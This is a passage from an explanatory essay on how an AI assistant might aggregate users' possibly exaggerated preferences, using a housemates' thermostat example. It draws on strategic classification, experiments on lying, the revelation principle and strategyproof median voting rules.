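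Commitment matters because the assistant will have a reason to abandon the rule. Once the housemates have responded to a weight of 0.59, their reports are reliable enough that the best weight is 0.74. Switching to it would cut the error to about 0.26 if they didn't notice. If they came to expect the switch, they would exaggerate more, and the weight would gradually fall back to 0.68.

The gain can be much larger when people with low ideals exaggerate most. The earlier example with a correlation of −0.99 had three equilibrium weights, the worst of which left 62 per cent of the variance in ideals unexplained. An assistant that publicly committed to a weight of about 1.5 would leave less than 1 per cent unexplained, and users would no longer have to guess which equilibrium they were in.

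Competition can make commitment harder. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a bank that deliberately underreacted to credit data would lose out to competitors that made full use of it, and one bank among many could do little to reduce manipulation.

Ball studies a partial form of commitment in which one organisation computes a score and another acts on it. A lender may be unable to promise to ignore useful information, but a credit-scoring company can commit to a formula and show the lender only the score. The lender can rescale the score but can't change the relative weights of the features in it. The best formula puts less weight than the lender would on some features, to discourage distortion, and more on others, so that the score remains correct on average. Committing to a formula doesn't help if there is only one feature, since the lender can undo any change in its weight by rescaling.

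In Ball's model, more commitment never makes decisions less accurate, but the improvement can be tiny. One of his examples combines two equally informative features, and people's ability to distort the second varies twice as much as their ability to distort the first. His equations imply that 37.7 per cent of the variance in quality is unexplained without commitment, 37.6 per cent with a committed score and 37.5 per cent if the lender can commit fully. Even with no distortion, 33.3 per cent would be unexplained, because the features are noisy.

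### Who goes first when both sides keep learning?

Users may learn to plan around an assistant's rule for discounting what they say, even if the assistant updates the rule every night and never commits to one. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that whoever adapts more slowly effectively moves first. When a rule changes within hours rather than months, people respond to how they expect it to change instead of to the current rule. The paper cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on.

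Zrnic and colleagues find that both sides can do better when the users move first. In their simplest case, a model predicts an outcome from data that people can shift upwards. Suppose everyone wants a high prediction and can freely shift their data by up to 2 units. If the prediction rule stays fixed, everyone shifts by the full 2 units whenever the rule gives the data any positive weight. The best weight is then 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, and people raise their predictions by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

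If the rule adapts quickly, a shift of μ leads to a weight of 1/(1 + μ²), so people gain μ/(1 + μ²). This gain is greatest when μ is 1, so people shift by half as much as they could and gain 0.5, instead of the 0.4 they would gain from the full shift of 2. The model's squared error, excluding unpredictable noise, also falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the data and the outcome are measured in suitable units.

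Everyone in this example shifts their data by the same amount, but the prediction formula cannot simply subtract that shift because it has no constant term. The example depends on this unusual restriction, since a formula that could subtract the shift would recover the original data whoever moved first. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for a classifier where only people with an unfavourable true label shift their data, so subtracting the same amount from everyone would not undo the manipulation.

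Both results also treat the users as one group that chooses a common shift. One person in a large population who exaggerated less would only lose, because she would not change the rule. Frankel and Kartik instead assume that each user takes the rule as given, so the results don't conflict with theirs. Housemates might exaggerate less if they agreed to do so together, or if the assistant learned a separate correction for each of them.

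Fast updating does not guarantee that the process will settle. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) simulated a decision rule based on three behaviours, the most informative of which was the easiest to fake. The rule's squared error was 0.27 before people responded to it and 3,961 afterwards. When the rule was retrained on all the data so far, the error fell to 626 after one round and 8.4 after two, but took about a thousand rounds to reach 1.96. When it was retrained on only the latest round's data, its weight on the easily faked behaviour swung between high and low and never settled.

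A rule that accounted for people's responses in advance had an error of 1.94 from the start. When its estimates of how hard each behaviour was to fake were badly wrong, its error was 10.8, still far below 3,961. The researchers chose this example to show how retraining can fail, so it isn't evidence of how often retraining fails.

### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tested the idea on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as how many calls they made and texts they sent. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan.

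In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example by giving them three shillings for each text they sent. The researchers used the participants' responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th.

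In the final stage, the researchers offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use looked like that of, for instance, a high earner. They randomly assigned either a standard prediction rule or one designed to account for manipulation. For income, the second rule put much less weight on outgoing texts, which people could easily change. Some participants saw the exact formula and a calculator showing how different behaviour would affect their payment. Others knew only what the app was predicting. The table shows the typical prediction error across income, intelligence and overall phone activity, the three characteristics tested.

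| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants don't know the formula | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Participants know the formula | $4.93 | $4.31 |

When participants knew the formula, the rule that anticipated manipulation had a 13 per cent smaller error than the standard rule. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent, but replacing the secret standard rule with a public one that anticipated manipulation raised the error by only 8 per cent. This is encouraging for commitment, because the public rule did not depend on secrecy.

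However, the predictions were poor. Normal phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. The new rule also did slightly better than the old one when the formula was secret, so its advantage may not come entirely from resisting manipulation. Participants who knew the income formula, which rewarded outgoing calls, made about 12 more of them a week, but the standard error was 9, so the difference could be due to chance.

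Most developers could not run such an experiment for every assistant. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their predictions correlated at 0.75 with the experimental estimates but were too low on average. An assistant that relied on these predictions would overestimate exaggeration and tend to give people's behaviour too little weight.

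## What does discounting do to people who report honestly?

In the lying-cost model, every user exaggerates, some more than others. But many people simply tell an assistant what they want, and an assistant that discounts what users say will discount their reports too if it cannot identify them.

Return to the house where the landlord's heating allowance gives everyone a reason to seem to like it warm. Suppose that the assistant serves many such houses and knows that a share h of users are honest, while the rest add g degrees to what they want. Someone who reports r has an ideal of r if she is honest and r − g if she is not. If the assistant considers all ideals equally likely (a flat prior), the report gives no clue about which kind of person sent it, so the chance that she is honest is still h. The assistant's best estimate is the weighted average of the two possibilities:

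hr + (1 − h)(r − g) = r − (1 − h)g.

Suppose an assistant expects a share h of users to report honestly and the rest to exaggerate by an amount g. If it can't tell them apart, it subtracts the average exaggeration, (1 − h)g, from every report. Its estimate is then too low by (1 − h)g for an honest user and too high by hg for an exaggerator.

With h = 0.6 and g = 3, the assistant subtracts 1.2 degrees. If the third housemate honestly asks for 23, it estimates 21.8, which is 1.2 degrees too low. If she wants 23 but asks for 26, it estimates 24.8, which is 1.8 degrees too high. Across all users these errors average zero, and the mean squared error is h(1 − h)g² = 2.16, compared with 3.6 for a credulous assistant. But the discounting assistant achieves this lower error by misjudging honest people, whose preferences the credulous assistant would estimate correctly.

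The discount also doesn't discourage exaggeration. The two estimates for the third housemate, 21.8 and 24.8, are three degrees apart, as 23 and 26 were under the credulous assistant. Exaggerating by three degrees is therefore worth £18 a month to her in both houses, at £6 of allowance per degree.

Honest users lose most when few users are honest. The assistant underestimates each honest user by 0.3 degrees if nine users in ten are honest, and by 2.7 degrees if only one in ten is. Exaggerators do best when most users are honest, because the assistant then discounts their reports less. In *Screening when some agents are nonstrategic*, Severinov and Deneckere (2006) find a similar effect for a monopolist whose customers privately know how much they want its product. Customers who are good at misrepresenting their demand benefit from the presence of customers who are not.

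### When the estimate matters and when only the ranking does

Suppose the landlord gives the warmest bedroom to whoever seems to want the most heat. The third housemate honestly asks for 23, and the middle housemate, who wants 21, asks for 24. A credulous assistant compares 23 with 24, and a discounting assistant subtracts 1.2 from each and compares 21.8 with 22.8. The middle housemate gets the bedroom either way. Subtracting the same amount from everyone doesn't change their ranking, so when only ranking matters, it neither harms nor protects honest people.

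The allowance depends on the estimate itself. Under the credulous assistant, honest housemates receive what the landlord intended and exaggerators receive £18 too much. Under the discounting assistant, honest housemates receive £7.20 too little and exaggerators still receive £10.80 too much. The landlord saves an average of £7.20 per person, partly by underpaying housemates who told the truth.

An honest person who shares a thermostat can gain from the discount. In a large building where six residents in ten are honest and the rest each add three degrees to their requests, an assistant that believes every report makes the building 1.2 degrees too warm. A discounting assistant gets the temperature right because its errors cancel in the average. In a house of three, the errors may not cancel. All three housemates are honest in about a fifth of such houses, and the assistant then sets 19.47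 degrees instead of 20.67.

### How many people are honest?

People lie surprisingly little even when lying pays and nobody can catch them, according to *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019). Economists had long assumed that people would lie in such cases. The paper combined data from 90 experimental studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Typically, a participant rolled a die or tossed a coin in private, reported the result, and received more money for some results than for others. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference.

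This method cannot show how many people lied, since any single report might be true. As a rough illustration, if a coin toss paid for heads but not for tails, and nobody who got heads reported tails, the average across the studies would correspond to about 23 per cent of the people who got tails claiming heads. That would put h at about 0.77.

Other results in the same paper do not fit a model in which every exaggerator adds the same g. In experiments with a six-sided die, people claimed the second-highest result more often than it would come up by chance, so some of them lied by less than they could have. People also lied more when a high report was more believable. Raising the probability of drawing the better-paid result from 10 to 60 per cent increased the share of people who lied to get it by almost 30 percentage points. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest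 and to look honest. If so, housemates may exaggerate mainly within the range of temperatures that sound normal.

The participants in these studies did not compete over a shared decision. *An Economic Approach to Consumer Product Ratings* (Beckett, 2013) came closer to the housemates' situation. In each round, one or more raters received a private clue about a new product, a number from 25 to 175, and could pay a small fee to send a rating from 0 to 200. Another participant saw only the average rating and chose between the new product and an old one worth 100. With one rater, 92 per cent of ratings matched the rater's clue exactly. This fell to 84 per cent with two raters and 77 per cent with five, and over 90 per cent of the remaining ratings were exaggerations.

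The raters had no conflict of interest, because they earned whatever the person choosing the product earned, minus the cost of rating. Housemates who want different temperatures have more reason to exaggerate, so 77 per cent is probably too optimistic for them. Some raters also exaggerated in a way that a discounting assistant would not expect. With five raters, the best response to a clue above 100 was a rating no more extreme than the clue, and often a milder one, but some raters sent a more extreme one. An assistant that assumed best responses would have corrected those ratings in the wrong direction.

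Beckett also found that people with extreme clues were more likely to send a rating. YouTube dropped its five-star ratings in 2010, after noticing that most were five stars and the next most common was one star. Some of those ratings must have come from people who honestly felt strongly and so bothered to rate. An assistant that treated every surplus of extreme reports as exaggeration would overestimate g and subtract too much from honest users' reports.

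Strategic behaviour may be more common on real platforms. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, cite a laboratory experiment in which over half of users consciously strategised. Their examples of strategising include avoiding a post for fear of being shown too many like it, so the figure does not measure exaggeration. They argue that removing the effects of strategy from user data is extremely difficult because users strategise for many different reasons.

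### People who cannot exaggerate

Some people report honestly because they don't know how to exaggerate or lack the means to. Researchers on strategic classification study this problem in settings where a rule accepts or rejects applicants, who can alter their data to pass. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) ask what happens when altering the data is harder for one group than another.

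Suppose a college wants every student whose true test score is at least 60, and that coaching raises scores without making students any better prepared. Well-off students will pay for coaching that adds up to 20 points, while poorer students can afford only enough to add 5. The college could admit exactly the students it wants by requiring a score of 80 if all applicants were well off, or 65 if all were poorer. With both groups applying, it might settle on 72. It would then admit well-off students with true scores as low as 52 and turn away poorer students with true scores just under 67.

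Hu and colleagues prove that the errors always go in this direction when the decision-maker anticipates manipulation and has to apply one rule to both groups: the only people wrongly accepted are from the group that can manipulate more easily, and the only people wrongly rejected are from the other group. In the example, the college misjudges well-off students across an 8-point range of true scores and poorer students across a 7-point range. The two ranges add up to 15 points wherever the college sets the requirement between 65 and 80. If the groups are equally large and scores are evenly spread, the college therefore makes the same number of mistakes at any requirement in that range. Its choice only changes how many of them are well-off students wrongly accepted and how many are poorer students wrongly rejected.

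Subsidising poorer students' coaching can leave everyone except the college worse off. Suppose the college cares most about not rejecting qualified students and requires a score of 65. If it subsidises coaching until poorer students can afford 15 extra points, it can raise the requirement to 75 and still admit every qualified applicant. The same poorer students get in as before, but many spend more on coaching despite the subsidy because they need so much more of it. Some well-off students lose their places, and others pay for more coaching. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can have this effect in their model too.

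*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures the harm to deserving people by what they have to spend to be accepted. It calls this the social burden and finds that it can fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. In the college example, a student with a true score of 67 needs five points of coaching to reach 72. The coaching costs a poorer student as much as a place is worth to her, and a well-off student a quarter of that. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) found, using credit-score data, that separate thresholds for each group can narrow the gap in burden. Hu and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can rarely treat groups differently in this way, especially if the law protects the characteristic that defines them.

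An assistant that discounts everyone's reports to correct for exaggeration will underestimate what a housemate tells it if she can't bring herself to lie. She is in much the same position as a student who can't afford coaching when a school adjusts test scores on the assumption that applicants were coached.

### People with rare and intense needs

With a flat prior, all honest users lose the same amount. In practice few people want 29 degrees, so a request for 29 looks more suspicious than a request for 21. Suppose that ideals follow a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of three degrees, as in earlier examples. With h still at 0.6 and g at 3, Bayes' rule gives the following results for honest users.

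| Honest user's ideal | Probability the assistant gives to her being honest | Degrees the assistant subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 83% | 0.5 |
| 21 | 64% | 1.1 |
| 23 | 48% | 1.6 |
| 29 | 11% | 2.7 |

The woman with poor circulation, who really wants 29, loses about five times as many degrees to discounting as an honest housemate who wants 18. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal temperature, her loss causes more than 25 times as much discomfort as the housemate's.

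In this population, about nine in ten people who ask for 29 really want 26, so the assistant's 26.3 is the best single estimate for all of them. It is a bad estimate for her, though. Insisting would not help, because an exaggerator could insist too, but a doctor's letter might. Doctors face a similar problem with sickle-cell disease, which can cause pain severe enough to need strong opioids. A patient in pain may ask for the same drug as someone who wants it for other reasons.

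Using the bell curve slightly reduces the benefit of exaggerating. A housemate who wants 23 degrees and asks for 26 now raises the estimate by 2.3 degrees instead of 3. This happens because the assistant discounts high requests more than low ones, which also disadvantages honest people who like it warm.

### One correction for everybody

American officials once proposed a uniform discount of this kind. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, they needed to value damage to places that most people would never visit. One method was to survey people about how much they would pay to prevent such damage. Respondents who will never have to pay can easily name too high a figure, whether to influence policy or because they haven't thought about their budget. In 1994 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration proposed halving the survey figures unless there was evidence for a different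 correction.

Later research suggests that no single discount factor would work. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, but some very high ratios raised the mean to about 2.6. Halving every answer would make an honest one 50 per cent too low and one with the median ratio about a third too low, while an answer three times the true amount would still be 50 per cent too high.

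The right correction also varies between people. In 1998, Sean Fox and colleagues compared hypothetical and real bids for pork, some of it irradiated to kill parasites. They found that people who favoured irradiation needed a smaller correction than people who did not. An assistant that learned g from requests about heating would therefore have little reason to apply it to requests about restaurants, or even to everyone in the same house.

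### Can a language model recognise an honest user?

An assistant that could tell honest users from exaggerators could leave honest reports alone. One built on a language model might try to do this from the wording of a request. Early tests, including those in David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024), suggested that such models trust people too much. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), Barkett, Long and Thakur collected 4,800 judgements from eight models. Models designed to reason before answering were less inclined than the other models to believe a statement, but still more inclined than people.

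Markowitz and Timothy Levine found the opposite bias in some of their 2025 experiments. In one comparison, a model correctly classified about 86 per cent of lies but only about 20 per cent of true statements. If 60 per cent of an assistant's users were honest, a detector with those rates would accuse about 83 per cent of all users of lying, and most of those accused would be honest. The same model leaned towards believing people when it judged what they said about their friends.

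These studies show that the direction of the bias can change with the setting, so a developer who tells a model to expect strategic users should check how it then treats honest ones. The results do not show that a current assistant would be too suspicious, because the models are now old and their task was to judge whether a statement was true, not to estimate how much someone had exaggerated what they want.

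### Is it unfair to discount an honest person?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that a listener wrongs a speaker by giving her too little credibility because of a prejudice about people like her. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whose true testimony a white jury refuses to believe. The jurors convict an innocent man, and they also insult him by not treating him as someone who can tell them what happened.

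An honest housemate whose 23 is discounted to 21.8 also receives too little credibility, on a subject she knows better than anyone else. But Fricker reserves the charge of testimonial injustice for cases of prejudice, and accepts that listeners can make innocent mistakes. An assistant that applies the same discount to everyone, based on good evidence of how many people exaggerate, is not prejudiced in her sense. The charge would be more convincing against an assistant that discounted one group's requests more heavily on thin evidence, for example because it had learned to distrust a dialect.

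Other philosophers think a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who stays sober at a reception where another guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home, his wife smells the wine and concludes he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, but he could reasonably feel she owes him an apology. An honest user might feel the same towards a developer whose assistant assumes that she exaggerates. The cases differ because the assistant only assigns a 40 per cent probability to exaggeration, whereas the wife has made up her mind. Still, the assistant acts on an estimate that is wrong about the user because of what other people have done.

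A defender of discounting can reply that believing everyone harms honest people too. Suppose the first two housemates honestly ask for 18 and 21 degrees, and the third exaggerates and asks for 29. An assistant that believes all three sets the temperature to 22.67 degrees instead of 20.67, which is two degrees further from what the honest housemate who asked for 18 wants.

A real example is school admissions in Boston, which until 2005 used the Boston mechanism, a system that takes families' rankings at face value. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) model sincere families, who rank schools honestly, and sophisticated families, who choose a best response. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes are the ones that would be stable if sincere students lost their priority to sophisticated students at every school except their first choice.

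In one example, three students compete for three schools with one place each. A sincere student likes school A best and school B second, and has the highest priority at B. She ranks A first but loses the place to a sophisticated student with higher priority there. By then another student has taken B by ranking it first, so the sincere student ends up at C, her last choice. Under the strategyproof alternative that Boston later adopted, she would have got B.

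The Boston data suggest that many families made this kind of mistake. Nearly 20 per cent of students listed two heavily oversubscribed schools as their first two choices, and 27 per cent of them received no place at any school they listed. A group of well-informed parents met regularly to discuss strategy, and its leader opposed replacing the mechanism. Pathak and Sönmez show why sophisticated families might want to keep it. In the equilibrium that is best for these families, each does at least as well as under the strategyproof alternative, and they also have reason to prefer that sincere families stay sincere.

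Honest families do not always lose, though. Under the Boston mechanism, a sincere student can gain priority at her first choice over other sincere students who ranked that school lower. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, show that in large markets where many students share the same priority, many sincere students can prefer the Boston mechanism and many sophisticated ones can prefer the alternative. Some groups may even gain from being sincere if others know they are.

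The Boston evidence supports the defender's claim that honest people can suffer when an institution believes everyone, but it does not show that a uniform discount would help them. In the contest for the warmest bedroom, the exaggerator keeps the same advantage after the discount. With the allowance, believing everyone costs the landlord money but does not hurt honest housemates, so the discount protects him at their expense. The defender's reply works best for a decision such as the shared temperature, where exaggerators would otherwise move the outcome away from what honest people want.

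### Does suspicion turn honest people into exaggerators?

An honest user who learns of the discount has a reason to exaggerate even if she only wants to be understood. If she wants 23 degrees and the assistant subtracts 1.2, she can ask for 24.2. If other honest users do the same, the assistant has to subtract more and they have to add more. If the original exaggerators keep adding three degrees, this ends when the honest users also add three. The assistant then infers everyone's ideal correctly, although no one reports it honestly. If the exaggerators respond by adding more, the escalation resumes.

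Suspicion may also make people less willing to cooperate. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one participant 120 points and let him transfer some to another, who received double the amount. The recipient could first impose a minimum transfer. With a minimum of 5 points, givers transferred about 12 points on average if the recipient imposed it and about 25 if the recipient did not. With a minimum of 20, the difference almost disappeared. Many participants said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

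In a 2012 paper, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They largely confirmed that control can make people less generous, but the effect was usually too small to make control counterproductive. Both studies measured generosity, not honesty. Daniel Houser, Stefan Vetter and Joachim Winter provide more direct evidence in another 2012 experiment, in which one participant first decided how much money to share with another. People who felt they had received an unfair share were more likely to lie afterwards about a coin toss that determined part of their pay. No one appears to have tested whether a discounting assistant provokes the same reaction, and it could not do so in users who never learn of the discount.

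If discounting led honest users to exaggerate, the harm might not show up in accuracy figures. Suppose a third of the honest users take offence and start adding three degrees, as the exaggerators do. The honest share falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the assistant now subtracts 1.8 degrees instead of 1.2. Its error for each remaining honest user grows by half, but the mean squared error across all users stays at 2.16.

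## Could the assistant get the same result by making honesty safe?

When an assistant discounts what users say, they have to work out how much to exaggerate, and those who never exaggerate get worse results. The assistant could work this out for them. It would ask each user for her true ideal, calculate the report that a self-interested person with that ideal would have sent, and apply its existing rule to that report. A user who told the truth would then get the same result as if she had exaggerated skilfully.

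Suppose the credulous assistant controls a dial without limits. In equilibrium, each of the three housemates asks for a temperature three times as far from 20 as their ideal, so they ask for 14, 23 and 29 and get 22 degrees. Now suppose the assistant asks for their ideals, is told 18, 21 and 23, and triples the distances itself before averaging. It sets 22 again. This is the same as adding the three reports and subtracting 40. The third housemate expects the other two reports to total 40, so she expects the temperature to be whatever she asks for, and she asks for her ideal, 23.

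The new rule produces the same outcome as the old one, with the same faults, but nobody has to lie to get it. The house is no closer to the 20.67 degrees the assistant was aiming for.

### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, any rule that turns people's messages into an outcome can be replaced with one that asks people for their private information directly. Under the new rule, honesty is an equilibrium and gives the same outcome in every case as the original equilibrium. This holds for any original equilibrium in which each person's message depends only on their own private information.

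The proof takes a few lines, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets it out in this form. Call the original rule h, and let sᵢ(θ) be the message that housemate i sends in equilibrium if her ideal is θ. The new rule takes the three reported ideals and calculates

h(s₁(θ₁), s₂(θ₂), s₃(θ₃)).

Under the new rule, the third housemate, who wants 23, cannot gain by reporting 24 while the others are honest. If she did report 24, the assistant would use s₃(24) for her instead of s₃(23), and the result would be the same as if she had sent s₃(24) herself under the original rule. That would not help her, because s₃(23) was already her best response. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, makes the same argument and remarks that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

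Allan Gibbard published the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, for strategies that are best whatever the others do. Several researchers, including Roger Myerson (1979) and Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin (1979), then independently extended it to equilibria in which people act on their expectations of one another. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces an older, related idea to Vladimir Burkov, who worked in Moscow on planning in organisations. In 1969 Burkov proposed giving each subordinate the plan that would be best for them if their report were true.

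The proof assumes that users are in equilibrium, which excludes level-k users with mistaken expectations. It also assumes that a false message has no downside for the user in itself, and that the assistant is trustworthy. Myerson imagines a mediator to whom everyone reports separately and in confidence.

Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, but the rule isn't strategyproof. It depends on the housemates' requests being confidential, so it would fail in a group chat where everyone can read them. If the third housemate saw the others ask for 18 and 21, she would know that their reports total 39, and she would ask for 24 to get her 23 degrees. The rule would also do badly with somebody who exaggerated out of habit. If the third housemate still asked for 29, the assistant would exaggerate her request further and set 28.

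### Outcomes that discounting cannot reach

An assistant that discounts what users say is also following a rule. If users know that rule and respond to it in equilibrium, the same ideal temperatures could lead to the same final temperature under an incentive-compatible rule, which gives users no reason to misreport their ideals.

For example, instead of accepting only the words "warmer" and "cooler", the assistant could ask the three housemates for their ideal temperatures, count every ideal above 20 degrees as 22.5 and every ideal below 20 as 17.5, and still set 20.83 degrees. The housemates would have no reason to lie, just as they had no reason to say the wrong word.

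The principle also gives a shorter proof that discounting cannot always produce the average of the true ideals when users can misreport freely. If it could, honesty would be an equilibrium under plain averaging, because plain averaging of honest reports gives the same outcomes. Honesty is not an equilibrium there, because the third housemate would rather ask for 29 than report their true ideal.

An example from Myerson's lecture shows more clearly how much incentives can rule out. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator would like a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, at a price halfway between the two values. If both are honest, a seller with a value of $0 gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. If he claims a value of $80, he loses the sale to the $20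 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45, so he lies.

To keep the $0 seller honest, the mediator has to make claiming $80 less profitable. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are eager to trade, and the other types are reluctant. Myerson considers plans that treat both sides alike and that neither would refuse to join. The plan with the most trade lets an eager person and a reluctant one trade only five times in six, and gives the eager one a profit of $20 when they do. An eager seller then expects a profit of $33.33 whether he lies or not. One meeting in twelve ends without a sale that could have benefited both people.

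Even a mediator who expected sellers to overstate their values and discounted their claims could not avoid this loss. If he could, the revelation principle implies that there would also be an honest plan with more trade, and no such plan exists.

### A system that exaggerates for its voters

In 1996 Lorrie Cranor and Ron Cytron proposed declared-strategy voting, in which people tell a computer what they want and the computer votes tactically for them in simulated elections. In one version, described in *Declared-Strategy Voting* (Cranor, 1996), the computer predicts the result, works out everyone's best ballot given that prediction, updates the prediction, and repeats until it reaches an equilibrium. Cranor argues that people could then state their sincere preferences, including how strong they are, without making their votes less effective. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval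 Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, hopes for a system that makes naive and sophisticated voters equally effective, something the Boston school mechanism did not do for its participants.

The clearest case is a rating system that LeGrand and Cytron described in *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity* (2008). The system treats each rating as the average that person would like to see. It works out how everyone would exaggerate if it simply averaged their votes, then reports the resulting average.

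Their example is the film *Videodrome*, which five critics rated 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, for an average of 0.716. Under plain averaging, the most enthusiastic critic could raise that to 0.74 by voting 1 instead of 0.88. The new system starts all five simulated votes at 0, then goes through the critics once, from the highest rating to the lowest, setting each vote to that critic's best response.

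| Critic's rating | Vote that would make the average equal the rating | Simulated vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 0 |

The simulated votes average 0.7, so the system reports 0.7. The median of the ratings is 0.8. LeGrand and Cytron prove that a single pass in this order always ends in an equilibrium. When several people have the same ideal, there can be several equilibria, but they all have the same average and so give the same result.

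On a dial from 15 to 25, the same method turns the housemates' honest reports of 18, 21 and 23 into simulated requests of 15, 23 and 25. The resulting temperature is 21, the same as when the housemates did the exaggerating themselves.

### Why lying to this system never pays

The short proof of the revelation principle does not cover this system, because it requires each person's equilibrium message to depend only on her own ideal, and these simulated requests depend on everyone's ideals. If the third housemate lied and told the assistant that she wanted 19, the assistant would change both her simulated request and the middle housemate's, which would go from 23 to 25. Under plain averaging, her lie would not change his request. Novikov points out that in such cases someone has to prove separately that honesty is an equilibrium.

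LeGrand and Cytron do so by counting people. At an equilibrium of averaging, everyone who wants it warmer than the outcome asks for 25 and everyone who wants it cooler asks for 15. Let p be the outcome's position on the dial, from 0 at 15 degrees to 1 at 25. Then 3p must be at least the number of people who want it warmer than the outcome, and at most the number who want that temperature or warmer. This holds at 21 degrees, where 3p is 1.8, one person wants it warmer, and two want 21 or warmer. No other temperature works, because 3p rises with the temperature and neither number does.

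Suppose the outcome, 21 degrees, is below the third housemate's ideal. If she reports an even higher ideal, the outcome doesn't change, because she still counts as one of the people who want it warmer than 21. If she reports a lower ideal, the outcome stays the same or falls, because lowering a report never raises the outcome, so neither lie helps her. The same reasoning in reverse applies to the first housemate, for whom 21 is too warm, and the middle housemate already has the temperature he wants.

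This makes the rule strategyproof. Even if the third housemate read the others' reports before sending hers, she could do no better than reporting 23.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin found a general reason to expect this. In Novikov's account, their result covers single-peaked preferences, where each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose people may have any single-peaked ranking of a finite list of temperatures, and a rule's only equilibrium outcome is always the one the designer wants. Then asking people directly for their rankings gives a strategyproof rule with the same outcomes.

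But honesty need not be the only equilibrium. If all three housemates reported 19, the temperature would be 19 and nobody could change it alone. They would have no good reason to do this, since none of them would ever do worse by telling the truth.

### Medians with fixed extra points

The rating system belongs to a family that Moulin (1980) had already described in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. Moulin considered rules that use only each person's reported ideal, treat everyone alike, and never choose an outcome when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. When n people have single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it chooses the median of the n reported ideals and n − 1 extra points that the designer fixes before seeing any reports.

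For the housemates, the extra points are 18.33 and 21.67, which divide the dial into thirds. In Renault and Trannoy's formula, the equilibrium of averaging is the median of these two points and the three ideal temperatures, which is 21. Burkov's school also found this link between averaging and medians, in work on panels of experts who might bias their assessments.

The third housemate's options show why such a rule is strategyproof. Without her report, the other four temperatures are 18, 18.33, 21 and 21.67. The median of all five must lie between the middle two of these, so the others' reports and the extra points give her a menu of temperatures from 18.33 to 21, whatever she reports. An honest report of 23 gets her the warmest one. Novikov explains that every strategyproof rule offers each person a menu that does not depend on their own report, then picks the item that would be best for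 them if the report were true.

The rule depends on where the extra points are placed. With one at 15 and the other at 25, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median of the three reports. With both at 15, the thermostat is always set to the lowest report, and with both at 25, to the highest. With both at 20, it stays at 20 unless all three housemates ask for it to be warmer or all three ask for it to be cooler.

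Freeman and colleagues proved that the rule using evenly spaced points is the only continuous strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and is also proportional, meaning that it gives the plain average whenever each person wants one end of the scale or the other. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) discusses this result. If three critics rate a film 0 and two rate it 1, the ordinary median is 0, and LeGrand and Cytron object that it ignores two of the five. Their own rule gives 0.4, the average.

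LeGrand and Cytron also let the simulated votes go beyond the range of the real ratings. For *Videodrome*, a range from −99 to 100 gives simulated votes of −99, −99, 2, 100 and 100, which average 0.8, the ordinary median of the real ratings. The average matches the median because the wider range pushes the extra points outwards until half lie below all the ratings and half above.

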